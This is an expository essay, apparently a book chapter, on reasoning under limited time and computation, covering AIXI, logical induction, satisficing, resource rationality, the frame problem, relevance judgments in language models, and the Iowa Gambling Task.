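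No computer could run this procedure. There are infinitely many programs, and the procedure would also require working out which of them run forever without giving an answer. This is Turing's problem again. So AIXI can only serve as a definition of ideal behaviour that real systems approximate.

The definition may not be as good as it first seems, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a language that gives most of the initial weight, or *prior*, to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from that routine.

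If the threat has about 99% of the weight, departing from the routine is worth at most about 1% of the maximum reward, so the agent will stick to any routine it expects to earn more than that. Experience doesn't help, because the threatening world looks exactly like the normal one to an agent that never disobeys. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI can settle for getting a third of the digits right, fewer than it would get on average by tossing a coin.

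Such a language need not be very perverse. Making ordinary programs about ten bits longer than usual is enough to give the threat a thousand times the starting weight of everything else. One could object that nobody would choose such a language, but there is no agreed test for which languages are natural, and the best-known attempt to find one failed.

A better remedy is to make the agent explore, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. For example, the agent can pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act for a while as though it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to explore enough has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a bad prior that stops AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on program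 length and running time, from taking any action.

AIXI has unlimited computing power, but whether it behaves sensibly still depends on starting assumptions that do not come from logic.

### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction instead starts with a reasoner that can be unsure about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

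The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices, and the time each takes to choose its trades on day n must grow no faster than a polynomial in n. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share every day will, once the theorem is published, make 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. If a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents, then ten of each cost 5 dollars and are worth at least 10 dollars.

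The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. It protects the reasoner against every bookmaker with a fast strategy, but not against one who has computed a remote digit of π.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this condition. Each day it pools the trades of a growing list of programs, limits each program to a budget, and searches for prices at which the pool can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices always exist because the programs must respond gradually to price changes. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would work for a statement like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents".

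This one condition implies that the price of every statement converges. In the limit, the prices form coherent probabilities, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. A statement that can be neither proved nor disproved gets a probability between 0 and 1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this happens because trades must stay within budget in every possible world that respects the basic rules of logic, so the market does more than bet on which statements will be proved.

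The more surprising results concern the market's behavior before the limit. Suppose a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let the $n$th statement be that it does so for input $n$. Each statement is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program, which may take far longer for each new input. As $n$ grows, the probability that the market gives the $n$th statement by day $n$ approaches 1, long before the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G.H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If nobody can efficiently predict remote digits of π, the market's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%, which is the answer Savage's gambler wanted to give.

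Logical induction is probably the best account so far of what it means to be reasonably unsure about mathematics. It is much less useful to a reasoner with a deadline, because all its guarantees hold only eventually. Changing the prices on any finite number of days leaves the market a logical inductor, so its prices for the first million days could be nonsense.

There is also no general way to work out how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day by which the statement's price would be above that threshold if the statement were provable. The price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below a dollar, so it would fail to exceed some threshold by the calculated day. Checking the prices on those days while also searching for a proof would then settle whether any given statement is provable, which no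 method can do.

The algorithm also has no way to focus on a particular question. Someone who needs to know by Friday whether a program is safe to run can't make it work on that program and ignore the rest of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the running time as abysmal, and present logical induction as a theoretical model not meant for practical use. They also list 17 properties that a good reasoner under logical uncertainty might have, of which their algorithm satisfies 12. No algorithm could satisfy all 17, because some conflict.

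### What faster machines change

Extra speed helps very little with truth tables. A machine that checks $10^{18}$ lines a second can finish a table for 84 propositions within a year, and a machine a million times faster can manage 104. Better methods often help far more, as the SAT solvers show, and an AI system that finds good shortcuts could draw consequences that no person would ever reach. But if P ≠ NP, every method for testing consistency will still be slow on some sets of beliefs. For undecidable problems, no method always works, however fast or ingenious it is.

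Faster machines therefore raise the limit but don't remove it. A data centre can work out in an hour what would take a person many lifetimes, but its beliefs will still have consequences it hasn't found, and working on one question will still leave it less time for others.

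## How to reason well with limited time and computing power

A reasoner that can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs has to decide when to stop thinking. The ideal rational agent is a poor guide to this decision because it never has to make it. Bounded rationality is the study of how to reason and choose well with limited information, time and computing power. Researchers disagree about whether a limited reasoner should still try to maximise something or just look for an answer that is good enough.

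### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon found no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that expected utility theory calls for. He proposed that they often look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, a strategy he named *satisficing* in 1956. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes the strategy in three steps. The person sets an *aspiration level*, the least they will accept. They search until an option meets it, and stop. If nothing meets it within a certain time, they change the level and keep searching.

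Simon's main example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. In that case, it can be rational to treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better.

Simon also worked out the lowest offer a seller should accept on any given day. It equals the amount she can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well afterwards. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third. On the last day she takes whatever is offered, which averages $15,000. So on the second day she should accept anything above $15,000. If she waits until the second day, she can expect $16,250 on average, so on the first day she should accept only an offer above that. This policy earns her $16,953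 on average.

To calculate this, she has to know how likely each offer is. A seller who doesn't know might hold out for $17,000 on the first day and $16,000 on the second, then take anything. She would get $16,890 on average, only $63 less. But a seller who started at $25,000 and came down by $1,000 a day would refuse every offer until the last day and average $15,000. Simon advised starting quite high, watching the offers and adjusting.

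The order of search also matters. Buyers arrive in an order the seller doesn't control, but a chess player can consider moves in any order, and Simon admitted he had no theory to predict which order people use. He found that satisficing saves a lot of work in chess. A player picks a promising move, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them refutes it. In two positions Simon tried, the next eight moves by each side could be played in about $10^{24}$ ways, and this method examined fewer than 100. These counts don't measure how good the resulting moves were.

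Satisficing also works when a person can't put everything they value on one scale. Someone choosing a job can set one minimum for salary and another for climate, without deciding how much sunshine is worth €1,000 a year.

Sometimes satisficing is the best possible strategy. Suppose an employer sees 100 candidates in random order, can't call anyone back, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. As Artinger and colleagues explain, the employer should turn down roughly the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them. The best of the rejected candidates sets the aspiration level.

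### Behaving "as if"

The economist Milton Friedman thought that how people reach their decisions mattered little to economics. He argued in 1953 that economists should judge the assumption that people maximise by its predictions, not by whether it describes their thinking. An expert billiard player, for example, makes shots as if she had calculated the angles with complicated formulas. Nobody thinks she does, but the assumption would predict her shots well. Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that Friedman and other leading economists had put the study of actual decision-making outside economics.

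Research on used-car dealers, which Artinger and colleagues review, gives some support to both. A standard economic model fits the average price of cars sold online and how widely those prices vary. But nearly all the dealers were satisficing. They started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. So two nearly identical cars at one dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer. The standard model does not predict how a dealer changes the price over time.

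Friedman's approach can be good enough for predicting averages but is less useful for predicting mistakes. The billiard formulas give the shots an expert would make, but not the ones she is likely to miss, because those depend on how she actually aims.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

I.J. Good, the statistician who proposed the accomplice who knows a digit of π, pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which a real agent has an interest in saving. He wanted to keep maximisation but include that time and effort in the calculation. For the €10 bet on a digit of π, this gives the sensible advice to guess if computing the digit costs €50, but to compute it if that costs less than €9.

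Cognitive scientists, among them Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, have developed this idea under the name *resource rationality*. The best procedure $h^*$ is

$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \, [\, U(h) - C(h) \,]$

where $H$ is the set of procedures that a given brain or machine can run, $U(h)$ is the expected value of the results of using procedure $h$, and $C(h)$ is the expected cost of running it. The philosopher Thomas Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, treats this cost as what the reasoner gives up by not using the same time, memory or energy for something else.

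For example, a reasoner has to choose between A and B, and its experience favours A by 70% to 30%. It can't read off this figure directly. It can only bring cases to mind one at a time, each of which supports A with probability 0.7, and go with the majority. Assume that A really is right 70% of the time. With one sample, the reasoner is right if it picks A and A is correct, or picks B and B is correct, so its expected accuracy is

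$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$

More samples make it more accurate, but by less each time. If a correct answer is worth 1, the results are as follows.

| Samples | Expected accuracy | Value if a sample costs 0.02 | Value if a sample costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.580 |

The reasoner should take one sample if the penalty per sample is 0.02, and five if it is 0.01. If the penalty is more than 0.08, the reasoner would do better to toss a coin than to sample.

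A reasoner that takes one sample will pick B, the less likely answer, 30% of the time. An observer who knew the odds would call this irrational, though the reasoner may have no better procedure. Some psychologists similarly defend people's errors in experiments.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian applied a related standard to computers. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. The standard applies to whole programs rather than single actions, so a bounded-optimal program can still take an action that is plainly wrong. Bounded optimality also differs from what Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call calculative rationality, in which a program would eventually find the best action, but possibly too late.

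Icard describes an example from Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten postcodes. The machine has several neural networks, and the more accurate ones may take longer to run. It uses the output of the most accurate network that has finished, and jams if the next parcel arrives before it has dealt with the last one.

The best program for a parcel-sorting machine depends on how much time it has for each parcel, as well as on its hardware. Suppose a fast network takes one second and reads 80% of postcodes correctly, and a slow one takes three seconds and reads 95%. If the machine has exactly three seconds for each parcel, the best program runs only the slow network. But if it has two seconds for half the parcels and five for the rest, and can't tell which is which, running only the slow network sorts 47.5% correctly,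 because it finishes in time for only half the parcels. Running the fast network first and then the slow one sorts 80% of the two-second parcels and 95% of the others correctly, or 87.5% overall.

Strict bounded optimality is hard to achieve, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker version, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program has this property if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match any other program on all sufficiently hard problems. For example, a program qualifies if it always needs twice the speed of the best one, but not if the speedup it needs grows without limit as the problems get harder.

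### When simple rules are more accurate

The simple methods described so far save effort but lose some accuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that simple rules can also be *more* accurate than complicated ones. They study *ecological rationality*, which is how well a way of deciding suits its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to birds looking for food. Where insects sit on plants and few are flying, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that hunts in the air, but elsewhere the opposite could be true.

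Statistics helps to explain how ignoring information can improve a prediction. A method's expected squared error has three parts:

$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$

Bias is how far the method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method had learned from a different sample of data. Noise is variation in the world that no method could predict.

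A café's first branch gets 100 customers a day. Its new second branch will average 110, though nobody knows this yet, and daily numbers vary with a standard deviation of 30. After four days, the manager could predict future days by averaging those four. This method has no bias, but its variance is 30² ÷ 4 = 225. She could instead ignore the new data and always predict 100, which has no variance and a squared bias of 10² = 100. Daily variation adds 30² = 900 to both, so the expected squared error is 1,125 for the average and 1,000 for the fixed prediction. The two methods tie after nine days, and from then on the average is better.

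On small data sets, giving every factor equal weight often predicts new cases better than using weights fitted to the data, because fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample. The psychologist Robyn Dawes used equal weights to predict whether couples would call themselves happily married, subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Only two of 30 happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no single rule of this kind does well on all the common test sets, so a person still has to know which rule to use where.

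Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton conclude that a mind can be better off with a collection of biased, specialised rules. The formula supports bias more clearly than simplicity. The café manager could predict the midpoint between 100 and her four-day average, which has a squared bias of 25 and a variance of about 56. Her total error would be about 981, lower than with either of the other methods. Bayesian statisticians do something similar when they combine data with a prior, and their methods can be as complicated as they like.

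The formula also applies only to squared error. If all mistakes count equally, as they do for yes-or-no questions, variance can help, because a method whose usual answer is wrong will be right more often if its answers vary. The distinction between bias and variance is useful for machines too, however one measures error. Researchers use it to define a language model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variation between attempts.

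### Three difficulties

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. Before computing a digit of π, the gambler has to estimate how long it will take, and might first wonder how carefully to make that estimate. If each decision needs another one before it, the gambler never starts computing the digit.

Icard replies that the reasoner doesn't have to calculate $U(h) - C(h)$. The formula evaluates a procedure from the outside, and a habit of guessing on small bets can be good even if nobody has worked out its value. This stops the regress, but it also means the formula provides little guidance to someone in the middle of a decision.

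A fixed schedule can sometimes spare a program from having to decide how long to think. The program could work on a problem for one second, then start again with a limit of two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the answer from the last attempt it finished. If someone interrupts it at any time after the first second, that attempt will have had more than a quarter of the total time.

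A more worrying objection is that a theorist can explain any behaviour by choosing the right cost. In the sampling example, one sample is optimal at a cost of 0.02 and five are optimal at 0.01, so either choice can look rational. Icard answers that a theorist must use the same conversion between resources and value for every procedure. This makes the theory testable. Taking one sample is best only if a sample costs between about 0.017 and 0.08. If a correct answer becomes ten times as valuable and the cost per sample stays the same, the best number rises to between five and 17. A person who still takes one is not resource-rational, or at least not in the way the theorist assumed. Icard's reply is weaker if the theorist can also choose what counts as a cost, and researchers have used energy, memory, computation steps and several measures of information.

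Finding the best procedure is itself often as hard as the original task, as Iris van Rooij and colleagues showed in 2019. Later work extended the point to evolution, which can't be relied on to find the best procedure either. Simon similarly thought that the mind's solutions to hard problems were somewhat arbitrary and probably not the best answer to any interesting optimisation problem.

This counts strongly against the assumption that human minds must be optimal within their limits. It is less of a problem for using the formula as a standard, since we can judge one procedure better than another without knowing the best one. In some cases we can also find the best one. With 100 networks, the mail sorter would have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sequences that go from less to more accurate, but Russell and Subramanian identified a class of designs for which a program can find the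 best arrangement efficiently.

### Machines with different limits

Simon noted that an organism's own physical and mental limits are part of the problem it has to solve, just like the limits the world imposes. The same is true of machines, but their limits differ from ours, so a good method for a person may be a bad one for a machine.

If a program can draw samples using almost no time or computing power, it should take thousands, and it will then choose A nearly every time. Its accuracy will approach 0.7 but never exceed it, because more sampling can't make up for weak evidence. Having more data can also change which method is best. Always predicting 100 customers is a good rule for someone with four days of records, but with 36 days the variance of the average falls to 25, well below the rule's squared bias of 100. A program with records from thousands of cafés would have even less reason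 to use the rule.

Machines also have an advantage in finding good procedures. Each person has to learn good habits individually, but a company can spend heavily to find one good program and then copy it to millions of computers. The cost of the search per use can then be tiny, though this doesn't help if the search is intractable.

Engineers still satisfice. They often want a program to be accurate, fast and unlikely to raise false alarms, but have no sound way to combine these goals into one score, so they commonly maximise accuracy and set a minimum standard for the others. More recent work tries to include a machine's limits in the model itself. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) describe a way to model agents for which forming memories is part of the decision problem, which lets researchers ask what is worth remembering.

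All the calculations above require someone to have listed what could happen. Leonard Savage, who raised the problem of the digit of π, thought that expected utility theory did not apply even to planning a picnic, because things can happen that nobody has thought of. A faster computer can compare more plans for the picnic, but its speed won't help it account for wasps if they are not on its list of things that could go wrong.

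## Deciding what is relevant: the frame problem, emotion and goals

A planner who remembers the wasps still has to work out what they affect. They are relevant to the jam and to a guest with an allergy, but not to the colour of the blanket. People make such judgments without noticing. Researchers discovered how hard these judgments are to explain only when they tried to program computers to make them.

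### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were describing actions in logic so that a program could prove that a plan would work. To prove that someone could look up a number and make a phone call, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book. A logical description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes, and this is called the *frame problem*.

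The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example with two rules. Painting an object a colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red chair blue in the house and then carries it into the garden. The rules imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't specify whether moving a chair changes its colour.

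Two more rules fix this: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting an object doesn't move it. Rules like these are called *frame axioms*, and the problem is that a program needs so many. Most actions don't change most properties, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the figure at about twice that, since a property such as "broken" needs one axiom for staying broken and another for staying intact. A household robot with 100 actions and 500 properties would need about 100,000, including one for an object keeping its colour when somebody uses the phone.

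A single default could replace nearly all of them: an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. But classical logic can't express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions. It is *monotonic*, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. If our premises imply that the chair is still blue after someone moves it, they still imply this when we add that the person moved it into a vat of red paint.

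*Non-monotonic* logics let new information cancel a conclusion. In McCarthy's version, facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and the program assumes no more abnormality than its premises require.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this goes wrong even in a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man who was alive at the start. Waiting normally changes nothing, so the gun should still be loaded and the man should die, with his death as the only abnormality. But the premises also fit a version in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. The unloading is the only abnormality in that version, so the two versions tie, and the logic supports only the conclusion that the man ends up either alive or dead.

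Yoav Shoham, another AI researcher, proposed preferring the version in which the abnormality comes as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, because the man dies after the wait. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that it might give the wrong answer if several years passed before the shot. They also complained that such a preference has to be justified separately for each kind of problem, so the logic itself contributes little.

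The computer scientist Ray Reiter found a way to stay within classical logic, which the full title of Reiter's *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991) describes as "a simple solution (sometimes)". Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, one lists everything that can change each property. For a property $F$, the *successor-state axiom* is

$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow P_F(a,s) \lor (F(s) \land \lnot N_F(a,s))$

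Here $s$ is a situation and $do(a,s)$ is the situation after action $a$. $P_F(a,s)$ means that the action makes $F$ true, and $N_F(a,s)$ means that it makes $F$ false. So $F$ holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action didn't make it false.

In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it. Similarly, the chair is blue if someone has just painted it blue, or if it was blue before and nobody has just painted it another colour. Carrying the chair into the garden doesn't paint it, so it is still blue.

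The household robot now needs 500 of these axioms and 100 more to state when each action is possible, along with statements that actions with different names are different actions. But the method assumes that the list of causes is complete and that every action has a definite result. If the list leaves out earthquakes, the robot can prove that a vase is intact after an earthquake has broken it.

It also leaves a lot of calculation. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher 1999) argues that successor-state axioms solve the problem of representation but not the problem of inference. To update its whole description, the robot has to apply 500 axioms after each action, even though most of what they cover hasn't changed. Thielscher's alternative describes the new state as the old one with a few changes, so the program doesn't have to recompute the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia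 of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

### Three robots and a bomb

A program can use these methods to work out what follows from an action, but not which consequences are relevant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difference in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but did not realise that the bomb would come out too.

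Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb goes off too.

The second robot has Harman's problem of useless consequences, and it also has a deadline. The third robot's method doesn't help because inspecting a fact in order to ignore it also takes time. What a robot should ignore also depends on its task. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, which also moves any spoon in the cup. If the robot is making tea, it should notice that it can now fill the cup, but the bare patch of shelf matters more if it is cleaning.

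The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could settle in advance what is relevant to a belief, because any belief might bear on any other. For example, a fact about trees can be evidence about the sun, since carbon in tree rings from around the year 775 preserves traces of what was probably an enormous solar storm. Fodor thought computation could explain specialised processes that draw on a limited stock of information, such as parts of vision. He saw no way for it to explain how people form beliefs in general, where anything might be relevant.

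Even the default assumption that most things stay the same depends on which properties we count. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. Excluding a silly property like this one requires a judgment about what matters.

One reply to Fodor is that computers can search huge collections quickly. A search engine can find, in a fraction of a second, every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up.

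Drew McDermott, who helped to devise the story about the gun, replied that people also overlook consequences of what they know, as beginners at chess do. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how a mind decides what to consider. He was right, but McDermott's reply makes the problem smaller. Since people don't find all the relevant facts, a theory of thought only has to explain how they find them often enough to get by.

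### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, thought the whole approach was mistaken. Suppose a program has a rule that oven temperature matters when someone is baking. To apply it, the program has to recognise baking, perhaps from the flour on the table. But flour means something else in a children's craft class, so the program also needs a rule for recognising craft classes. That rule will depend on further features whose meaning also varies with the setting. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

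Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued that people stop following rules as they become experts. A learner might change gear at a fixed speed because an instructor said so. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the hill and the wet road all at once, and usually can't state a rule that covers them. Many AI researchers assumed instead that experts still followed rules, only faster and unconsciously.

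Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, sets out the view that the frame problem arises partly from the assumption that intelligent behaviour works by consulting representations of the world. Dreyfus, following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, thought that a person in a familiar kitchen sees a cup as something to drink from, without starting from neutral facts about it and working out their significance. Some robot builders in the 1980s similarly did without a central model of the world, but Dreyfus complained that their robots responded only to fixed features and so avoided the frame problem without solving it. He preferred a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which past experience shapes the patterns that brain activity settles into.

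The regress is a serious difficulty for a system that needs a rule for applying every rule. But it stops if the system at some point just responds as evolution or training has shaped it to, much as Carroll's regress stops if a thinker is disposed to draw the conclusion. Dreyfus accepted this for people. The argument allows a machine to have such responses too, as long as nobody has to write them down as rules. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers therefore argued that an artificial neural network would generalise as people do only if it also had human needs and emotions and a similar body.

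### Is judging relevance computation?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and argue that no algorithm can fully capture how living things judge relevance. They use Leonard Savage's contrast between a small world, where all the possibilities are laid out in advance, and a large one, where they aren't. They argue that an algorithm always works in a small world because somebody has fixed the symbols and operations it can use. An organism has to turn its large world into a small one before it can calculate anything.

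They give several reasons why an algorithm couldn't decide what is relevant. Nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter, and the features that matter in different situations have no defining property in common. Searching for the right description of a problem is also a problem that needs a description, which starts another regress. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because someone has to know what is relevant before they can tell which rule fits.

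Jaeger and colleagues start their own account with goals. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. A bacterium that finds food and a toxin in the same place, for example, has to balance attraction against avoidance. They think that machines have only the purposes people give them, so nothing is ever really relevant to a machine.

A fixed set of symbols probably doesn't confine a program to a small world. A program that reads text made from 100,000 possible word pieces could be given any of $10^{5000}$ texts of a thousand pieces, and these can be about picnics, solar storms or things nobody has thought of yet. The human eye also has a fixed set of receptors, and this doesn't limit people to a fixed list of topics. Nobody can list everything that evolution might produce, but the same is true of what a program might do. Turing showed that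 no method can even predict, for every program, whether it will finish.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but they don't prove a corresponding theorem about relevance. They also accept that a program can mimic relevance judgments to some extent. Without an account of where the imitation must fail, it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to provide evidence against their conclusion.

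### Relevance in language models

Dreyfus's argument against explicit rules doesn't apply directly to language models, since nobody wrote rules of relevance for them, but the argument of Jaeger and colleagues does, because language models are algorithms.

Most of these models use a mechanism that engineers call attention. The network turns each word piece in a text into lists of numbers. To determine how much piece $i$ should draw on piece $j$, it compares a list $q_i$ for the first with a list $k_j$ for the second, and converts the results into shares. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share is

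$w_{ij} = \dfrac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$

where the sum runs over all the pieces that piece $i$ can draw on. If three pieces score 3, 1 and 0, their shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model does this many times over in successive layers, and training adjusts the numbers that produce the lists. The shares alone don't reveal why a model gave a particular answer, but they are a way of weighting information that no programmer specified case by case.

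Within a text, any piece can affect how the model handles any later piece. That is close to what Fodor thought computation couldn't manage, though it takes a lot of computation, because a text of 1,000 pieces has about 500,000 pairs and one of 100,000 pieces has about five billion. What the model learned in training is spread across the numbers in its network, so it has no list of beliefs to search. Dennett had expected any intelligent agent to store its knowledge in some such way. People know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, for example, but the brain probably doesn't store this as a separate sentence.

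Language models do well on many problems that hand-written rules could not solve. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which the machine must work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, and other sentences depend on different facts about the world. Levesque expected that a machine would need something like thought to pass. By about 2020 language models were getting more than 90% right.

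More recent tests show that models still have trouble judging relevance. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared few words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. With texts of about 32,000 word pieces, most of the 12 models scored less than half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99% to 70%. This is the same difficulty as in the banana and mandolin problem, since finding a matching word is easier than realising that a fact matters.

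Models can also use facts that they should ignore. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, at least tripled the error rate of some reasoning models. The models still got most of the problems right. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments, so the figures are out of date, but they show what kind of failure to look for.

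Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that models which write out steps, test them and try again really do reason. But they consider this reasoning brittle because the models lack common sense and *grounding*, the experience that connects words to things. The models can therefore treat two similarly worded cases as alike even when the causal relationships in them differ.

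This may be right, but their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether a lack of grounding causes the errors. Maths exercises rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model could have learned that everything in an exercise is there for a reason. Children learn this too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils worked out an age from the numbers, even though they had bodies, needs and plenty of experience of the world.

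Dreyfus was largely right that researchers wouldn't get far by writing down rules for common sense. The further claim that a network would need a human-like body to generalise as people do looks much weaker now. Language models probably did pick up their sense of what matters from text written by people with bodies, but that explains where the ability came from and doesn't show that the models lack it.

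### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

Feelings, rather than rules, may determine what people think about. The neurologist Antonio Damasio came to this view by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead and above the eyes. Several had normal intelligence and memory but managed their lives badly. Damasio once offered such a patient two dates for the next appointment. The patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio then suggested the second date, and the patient accepted immediately.

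Damasio explains this with his *somatic marker hypothesis*. When a person considers an option that has gone badly before, the brain brings back some of the bodily state that went with the bad result, such as a tightening stomach. This signal marks the option as bad, so the person can drop it without working through all its consequences. According to Damasio, patients with this kind of damage can still reason about options but no longer get the signal.

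Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to test such patients. A player gets $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a penalty. The experimenters don't reveal how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result over ten cards |
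|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept choosing A and B. In 1997 the same group ran the task with ten healthy players and six patients, measured how much their skin sweated, and stopped them regularly to ask what they knew about the game. The healthy players began to sweat when about to pick from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the decks differed, and the other three still chose well. The patients never sweated in anticipation, and three of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

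This looked like evidence that the body can guide a decision before the mind understands it, but the experimenters had asked open questions, such as what the players knew and how they felt about the game, and a cautious player might not mention a half-formed opinion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players and much more specific questions, asking them to rate each deck, estimate its results, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge good enough to explain their choices.

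So the early good choices don't require an unconscious signal. Damasio's group replied that their hypothesis never required the signals to come before knowledge, and that it still explained why some patients knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland suggested that those patients might have trouble unlearning an early preference for the bad decks, A and B, which look best at first because their wins are bigger and the heavy losses come later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards to remove this early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players.

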